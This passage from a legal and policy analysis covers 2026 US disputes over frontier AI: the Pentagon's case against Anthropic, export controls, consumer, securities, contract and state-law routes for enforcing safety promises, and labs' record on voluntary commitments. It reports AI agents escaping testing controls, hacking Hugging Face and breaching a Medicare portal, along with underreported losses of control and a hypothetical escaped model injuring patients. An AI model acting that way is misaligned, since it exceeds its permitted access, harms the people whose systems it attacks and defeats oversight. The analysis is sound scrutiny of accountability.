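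Under the statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* records her findings that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond and that the Pentagon had ignored safeguards set by Congress, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures. On 27 August she set aside the designation under the first statute, ruling that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record of the government's evidence as "slim."

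Challenges under the second statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

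Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product. Bad intent was not necessary, because the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

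The rulings can stand together because the statutes are worded differently, but one win was enough for the government to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. The Pentagon can still remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in that work, though the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

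If the September ruling survives, the Pentagon could in principle use the same definition against any company whose model declines a task the military wants done. That would include every frontier developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. This could become awkward, as Anthropic's year shows. In March the Pentagon penalised it for restrictions that were too tight, and in June the Commerce Department restricted it over safeguards that were supposedly too loose. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because hacking and surveillance are different tasks, but Anthropic could not have learned from any published standard how to satisfy both departments.

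### When a request becomes coercion

The Constitution sets some limits on informal pressure. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and sent its lists to the police. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and a police officer visited him to ask what he had done about them. The Supreme Court observed that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and ruled that the commission had engaged in censorship by intimidation.

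In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim against Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator. Vullo had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its legal violations if it stopped providing cover to gun groups. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it to punish or suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges can consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to bad consequences for refusing.

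By those tests, the pressure on OpenAI is a close case. Officials reportedly "asked", which is fairly mild wording. But Lutnick is said to have "warned" Altman, and he had authority over exports and had just used it. Altman made clear that he disliked the arrangement, which suggests he did not feel entirely free, though he never said publicly that anyone had threatened him. Lutnick is not reported to have mentioned export controls on the call. Kessler spelled out the consequences of not cooperating only in July, after GPT-5.6 was on general release. A company that received a similar request today could cite his testimony and would have a stronger case.

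A company relying on *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would have to show more than coercion, because those cases protect speech. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to rule that a chatbot's output is speech. The government would also argue that it delayed GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do to a computer network, not because of any opinion it might express. A court would probably accept a short delay on that ground if officials had evidence of the danger. It should be much less willing to accept a delay imposed because the model's answers were politically unwelcome or its maker had criticised the president.

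The second situation is close to what Judge Lin found in the supply chain case, where Anthropic's public statements were plainly speech. That claim is also easier to prove, because Trump and Hegseth had posted their reasons on social media. A company that gives in after a phone call may have no evidence to show a judge. Even if it wins its case, it may not get damages, since an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Customers who lose access would find it even harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own choices, had caused the harm.

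### Speed and unequal treatment

The slowness of ordinary rulemaking is a good argument for powers like these. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, and officials could lift the controls just as quickly when Anthropic changed its safeguards. Secrecy can also be reasonable, because people could learn how to use a jailbreak from a public explanation of it. If Sacks's account is right, officials asked Anthropic first and turned to export law only when it refused.

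The Fable case is nevertheless weak evidence for acting quickly. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and officials reportedly raised no objection when it announced the release. Then they forced the model offline after a report whose importance is still in dispute. The order also cut off American companies that were using the model to defend their own systems, a use nobody in the government had called dangerous. A power to restrict only the risky function, or a few days' notice to fix it, might have achieved as much with less damage.

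If the system is voluntary, companies should occasionally refuse the government without being punished. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the supply chain designation followed. By Sacks's account, it later refused to fix or withdraw Fable, and the export letter followed. OpenAI agreed to the government's request and launched 13 days late. Other companies can conclude from these cases that refusing is risky, even if no one threatens them. An outsider who sees them cooperate cannot tell whether they agree with the government or fear it.

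There is also some evidence of favouritism, though it is weaker. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Fable was already in public use when officials learned of the jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 had not been released, which could explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. The administration also delayed OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with it. Without published criteria, officials have no good way to show that they treated the two companies equally, and they face little risk of being held to account if they did not.

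Members of both parties raised this at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Just Security had suggested in June, as a modest remedy, that the department publish guidance on the kind of threat that worried it, what a developer must do to remove that threat, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

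## When a voluntary commitment becomes legally enforceable

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon could act against Anthropic without accusing it of breaking a promise. A broken promise raises separate legal questions, which people outside the federal government can often take to court. No American law makes a company do everything it has announced, but a company may be legally responsible for a promise that misled its customers or investors, that it wrote into a contract, or that shows how careful it should have been. California and New York go further, with laws about the safety plans that frontier developers publish.

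### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or use. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Since the late 1990s, it has used this test against companies that broke their own privacy policies, many of which the law did not require.

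Only the FTC can sue under section 5. It usually gets an order telling the company to stop the practice, and the order often requires years of outside assessments. A first violation normally brings no fine, because Congress reserved civil penalties mainly for companies that break an existing order or rule. Facebook's 2019 fine was for breaking an order it had accepted in 2012.

Many safety promises, such as "We take safety seriously," are too vague for this test because they contain no claim that could turn out to be false. A specific promise about the future is not deceptive just because the company later breaks it, but it may be deceptive if the company never had a realistic plan to keep it. The FTC's leaders can also lose interest. In December 2025, the commission set aside an order against the AI writing company Rytr that it had approved a year earlier.

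The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). A senior official said the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC could therefore pursue a company whose model hacked its customers, even if the company had made them no promises.

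On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The marketing material is the most useful for identifying broken promises, because investigators can compare it with the incident records. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies.

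The FTC appears not to have accused anyone of a violation by early December. Baker Botts reported that the Super Intelligence Force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he may prefer suing under existing laws to asking for new ones.

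### State attorneys general and the nonprofits' suit

States have their own consumer protection laws, often with stronger remedies than the FTC's. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but Bonta alleges that it missed or ignored signs that its models were escaping before they attacked Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents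 more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the technical reports it has published since July.

Bonta's case against OpenAI is the closest current test of whether a court will enforce a frontier developer's safety assurances. He wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty could be large, depending on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

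Other states have made similar arguments about ChatGPT. Florida sued in June over claims that ChatGPT was safe, and in September asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), eight states each sued in their own courts on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks.

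California also lets private plaintiffs sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) did so on 12 November, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, they allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They call this conduct a public nuisance and cite the chief executives' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation.

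The nonprofits claim they lost time and money by diverting both from other work to deal with AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which makes the claim more plausible. The remedy they want is a much bigger obstacle. A judge can order a company to stop a particular unlawful practice, but would probably hesitate to halt a whole industry's research. California judges can also decline cases under this law that would require them to settle complex economic policy. The suit also depends mostly on claims of danger rather than of broken promises. The court had issued no order by mid-November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, and appears to have issued none since.

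### Repeating a promise to investors

A company that repeats a safety promise to investors faces stricter rules. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, investors can win damages if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and they relied on it and lost money as a result. The SEC can also sue, without having to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

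Companies' statements about their own safety have led to large settlements. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders sued over how the company had described its safety record. The case settled for $265 million.

Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements of values. In a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court called such codes "inherently aspirational". Congress has also protected companies that make honest forecasts and attach meaningful warnings, so a statement such as "We expect to hire an auditor this year, but may not find a suitable one" would be hard to challenge in court.

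However, Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection, which matters to Anthropic because it has filed for one. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a misleading registration statement can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Warnings help a company's defence unless they present something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2023 an appeals court let investors proceed with claims that Facebook had described the misuse of users' data in this way.

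### Putting a promise in a contract

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange, in terms definite enough for a judge to apply. The accord is unlikely to qualify because the government promised the companies nothing in return and the terms are loose. Even if it did, a member of the public could enforce it only if the parties had clearly meant to give outsiders that right.

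Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A hospital might qualify if it bought an AI system because the developer gave the hospital a written promise of an outside audit. Someone who read about the accord in a newspaper almost certainly would not.

CAISI's testing agreements might qualify as contracts. Anthropic's June promise to work with officials on future releases is a stronger candidate than the accord, because the company got its products back on the market in return. But courts mostly award money for a broken contract, and the loss from a government test that never took place is hard to measure in dollars. Officials would find it easier to restrict the product again than to sue.

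Customers have more to gain from contracts. A bank could make annual safety audits a term of its contract with a developer, then cancel or claim its losses if no audit took place. If the customer is a federal agency, a developer that knowingly bills the government while hiding its failure to meet an important contract term can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the broken term must have mattered to the government's decision to pay.

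Even a strong claim can fail if it is filed too late. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that a jury decided he had waited too long to sue.

### Directors who receive safety reports

Many American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision and later cases, directors are liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

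A plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, and carelessness or a mistake is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Yet some cases have succeeded since 2019, when Delaware's highest court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. A similar case against Boeing's directors, brought after two 737 MAX crashes, settled for $237.5 million in 2021.

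The accord could make these cases easier to prove, because companies that follow it would send audit findings to a board committee. A shareholder who obtained the committee's papers could show what each director knew and when. A director who read three reports of models escaping from tests and asked no questions would be in a worse position than one who never received them. But a board with no reporting system would be open to the Blue Bell argument.

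Delaware judges apply the duty mainly to breaches of law and are much more reluctant to second-guess business risks. Ignoring a voluntary accord is not illegal, but a company whose model breaks into someone's computers may face claims under computer crime laws. The route also depends on where a company is incorporated. xAI was organised under Nevada law, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Nevada generally makes directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law.

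### Common practice and negligence

A person harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence without relying on any promise. To recover damages, the person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm.

Voluntary commitments matter here because judges and juries look at what other companies do when they decide what was reasonable. If five large developers have outsiders check their containment systems and a sixth does not, the injured person's lawyer will ask why the sixth didn't do the same. This is the legal risk behind Ropes & Gray's warning about voluntary frameworks.

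Common practice is only evidence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer could therefore lose even if none of its rivals had hired auditors. It could also win by showing that it had used another check that was just as good.

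Causation is likely to be the hardest part. The injured person must show that an audit would probably have found the fault and that the company would have fixed it in time. Courts also often refuse damages for purely financial losses, which are the usual result of a hack. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from using the model's autonomy as a defence. Duball reported that lawyers in a class action over the Hugging Face hack also argue that autonomy is no defence, but they rely on California's computer crime statute instead of negligence.

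### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, avoids most of these difficulties. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and update it at least once a year.

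The law requires a company to write its own framework, covering ten listed subjects such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, and then to follow it. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to show that a customer was misled or that anyone was hurt. Private citizens cannot sue a company for breaking its framework, but employees can sue if it retaliates against them for reporting dangers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

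The weakness is that companies choose most of what they promise. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 left the audits out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A company's framework must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but a company that uses them very little can say so.

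The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of harm such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face hack fell far below those thresholds, which may be why Bonta reportedly sued under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law instead.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the agreed version requires plans to be specific enough for a reader to easily tell whether the company has followed them. If that requirement is in the final text, the act addresses vagueness much more directly than SB 53 does. The agreement also created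 an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general brings the cases.

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatens both acts, but the federal government does not appear to have sued over either. Its main target has been a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued to block that law in April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July.

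The Justice Department argued that the Colorado law required discrimination by race and sex, an argument that would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. xAI also argued that forcing a company to publish information about its practices violated its freedom of speech. That argument could work against both laws, since in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. California could reply that a framework about biological weapons and stolen model weights is much further from political opinion than content moderation is. Congress could also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act by statute.

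### A signatory with no auditor

Suppose a developer, Company K, signed the accord, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and missed the deadline. Nobody can sue K for that alone, but each of these routes might work if other facts were true.

| Route | What else would have to be true | Who could sue | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | K told customers it had an auditor, or agreed to the deadline with no plan to meet it | The FTC | Good for a false claim, poor for a missed plan |
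| State consumer law | Much the same, with the public likely to be deceived | A state attorney general, and in some states a customer | Similar, with possible fines |
| Securities law | K misled investors about the auditor | The SEC, or investors who lost money | Fair if the audit mattered to K's value |
| Contract | A customer's contract required the audit | The customer | Good, but damages may be small |
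| Directors' duty | Directors knowingly ignored serious warnings and K suffered for it | Shareholders, for K | Poor |
| Negligence | A model caused harm that an audit would probably have prevented | The injured person | Poor to fair |
| SB 53 | K's published framework promised the audit by that date | California's attorney general | Good |
| RAISE Act | K's New York plan promised an audit and K still has none | New York's attorney general | Fair; the law is new |

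The FTC's case depends largely on what K wrote after signing. Suppose K's website tells business customers in January that "independent auditors check our safety controls". That claim is specific and false, and a hospital choosing between K and a rival might well rely on it. The FTC would have a strong case even if someone in marketing had published the page too early. If K had written that it was still looking for an auditor, the FTC would need emails showing that K never intended to hire one.

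The timing of the statement also matters for investors. If K sells shares in February under a registration statement that falsely describes the auditor as already hired, buyers do not have to prove that K intended to deceive them. They would still have to convince a court that the audit was important to a reasonable investor, and K could avoid damages by showing that its share price fell for another reason. If K only repeated the promise in December and missed the deadline by a few weeks, investors probably have no case.

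The negligence and directors' cases would arise only after something worse happened. Suppose one of K's models escapes from a test in March and disables equipment at a hospital, injuring patients. K's alarm had been disconnected since November, which an auditor's standard first check would have caught. The patients could cite the other signatories' use of auditors as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Shareholders would need more, such as minutes showing that K's directors knew the alarm was disconnected and chose to do nothing.

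California can penalise K under SB 53 even if there has been no accident. If K copied its accord promise into its framework, including the deadline, it broke that framework on 1 January and could owe up to $1 million. If the framework says only that K "may engage third parties where appropriate", California has nothing to enforce. New York could not penalise K for missing the deadline itself, because the RAISE Act takes effect the day after. It might still act if K promised an auditor in its New York plan and continued without one after the Act took effect.

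### Whether enforcement makes promises weaker

One objection to enforcing voluntary commitments is that companies will respond to the legal risk by promising less. K would have faced less legal risk if it had never named a date. Lawyers already give similar advice. Ropes & Gray warned clients that information they share through the government's clearinghouse for software flaws could later be disclosed under subpoena. This is a particular problem under SB 53, because a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break it than one with a weak framework.

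This is a serious drawback, because even an unenforceable promise can be useful. Engineers can quote it to their managers, and journalists can ask about it. If companies replace "we will" with "we aim to", as they did in December for the meetings of their board committees, engineers and journalists will find it harder to hold them to their promises.

But a company that breaks a promise does not automatically break the law, and most of these routes allow an honest change of plan. The FTC and investors mainly have a case when a company misdescribes what it is doing or intends to do. Under SB 53, a developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. K could have protected itself in December by announcing that it needed until March. Customers are also better off with a recognisably vague promise than with a precise one the company doesn't intend to keep.

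Privacy policies are a useful precedent. Companies kept publishing them after the FTC began suing companies that broke them, partly because California has required them since 2004 for commercial websites that collect personal data from its residents. But many policies became long and evasive. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York's requirement that plans be specific would make evasion harder. Neither law sets a general minimum for how much safety a company must promise, so a cautious lawyer can still recommend a weak framework, although customers, rivals and the company's own staff will be able to read it.

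## Whether companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments

All six companies that signed the September accord had made voluntary safety promises before. Five did so at the White House in 2023, and all six signed commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Hardly any of those promises carried a legal penalty for breaking them, so the record since then shows how the companies act when breaking a promise puts little more than their reputation at risk.

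### The White House and Seoul commitments

President Biden's White House announced the first promises on 21 July 2023, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined a year later. The three-page text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

- test models before release, with outsiders as well as staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons
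- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what each model can and can't do, and how the company tested its safety
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

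An Associated Press report noted that day that the text did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account (PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023)). Some of the wording was too vague for anyone to break. For example, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then on the market, so a signatory that never trained such a model had very few obligations.

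The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025, as the law firm Freshfields noted.

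The firmest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It has no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them later.

### Scoring the White House promises

The most thorough check on the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on each question, agreed 76% of the time, and settled their disagreements with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own documents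 showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. Companies that signed first generally did better:

| Joined | Scores, in per cent |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 |

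The scores differed even more between promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. All 16 had published what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements.

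These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so publicly scores zero, and silence may be sensible because describing the defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. Scores can also be too high, since a company can get a point for a policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

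A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its commitments, and a high score is only somewhat better evidence that it kept them. The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, would probably have earned its point for outside testing anyway, because it had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

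### Counting and grading the Seoul frameworks

Whether a company has published a framework is much easier to check. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published one. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Fewer companies kept the commitment if the document had to contain everything promised. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, judged that most of the original sixteen companies had failed on at least one component, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

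The frameworks commit companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualified expensive commitments, such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues scored only the texts, not what the companies did.

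A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and with those included, weakenings made up just under half of all the changes.

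Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes. If a vague mention of the type of commitment that changed is counted as identifying it, that falls to 30%. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. xAI published no account of its revisions.

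Claude models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. This is a possible conflict of interest, because the study includes Anthropic, which makes Claude. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change properly, so the 64% could easily be off by several points. The finding that weakenings greatly outnumbered strengthenings is more reliable, because two other Claude models both found the same pattern when they recoded a sample.

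Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers more than promises. They used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026, and no company did better than a C+. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and companies gain credit on a few indicators for answering its survey or endorsing a statement it organised, so the exact grades deserve some scepticism. The index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This is easy to check against the published documents.

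### Four episodes from 2026

Anthropic's change was the most striking because its promise had been the strongest. Since 2023 the company had said it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced its binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and got credit for it.

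Anthropic publicly withdrew its old promise to pause, and there is no public evidence that it was due to pause at the time. As far as outsiders can tell, then, it did not break the promise. Its new position is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which it also signed, although a company that sets its own thresholds can always argue that it has not crossed them. Anthropic was open about loosening the pause but less open about the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 56 commitments that the company weakened, removed or moved, and four that it strengthened. Anthropic never mentioned in its account of the revision that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

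In September, OpenAI held back Astra 6.1 after it failed the company's internal safety tests, which suggests that companies do keep some of their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is otherwise scathing about voluntary commitments, but it acknowledges that several developers have delayed or restricted models because of internal test results.

The Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect a launch, but weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny. OpenAI announced the decision two months after its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the day before OpenAI's president went to the White House to sign the accord. The public also cannot see which test the model failed or by how much. In July the Future of Life Institute had complained that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers, but in this case the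 leaders either agreed with the advisers or chose not to overrule them.

In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

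It is hard to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke. In 2023 it committed to sharing information about safety risks with governments. Read broadly, that commitment covers a breach by OpenAI's own agent, but it set no deadline and did not mention foreign governments. In the institute's survey, carried out before the breach, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. A specific rule, such as "tell the affected government within 72 hours", would have made it clear whether OpenAI had complied.

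On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

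Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can reveal too much to an evaluator, and a company can interpret "sensitive" broadly when it dislikes what the evaluator is learning. The messages would probably settle the question, but they are not public. An outside evaluator depends on employees to answer its questions frankly. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, other staff may now be more guarded with METR, whether or not the company intended that.

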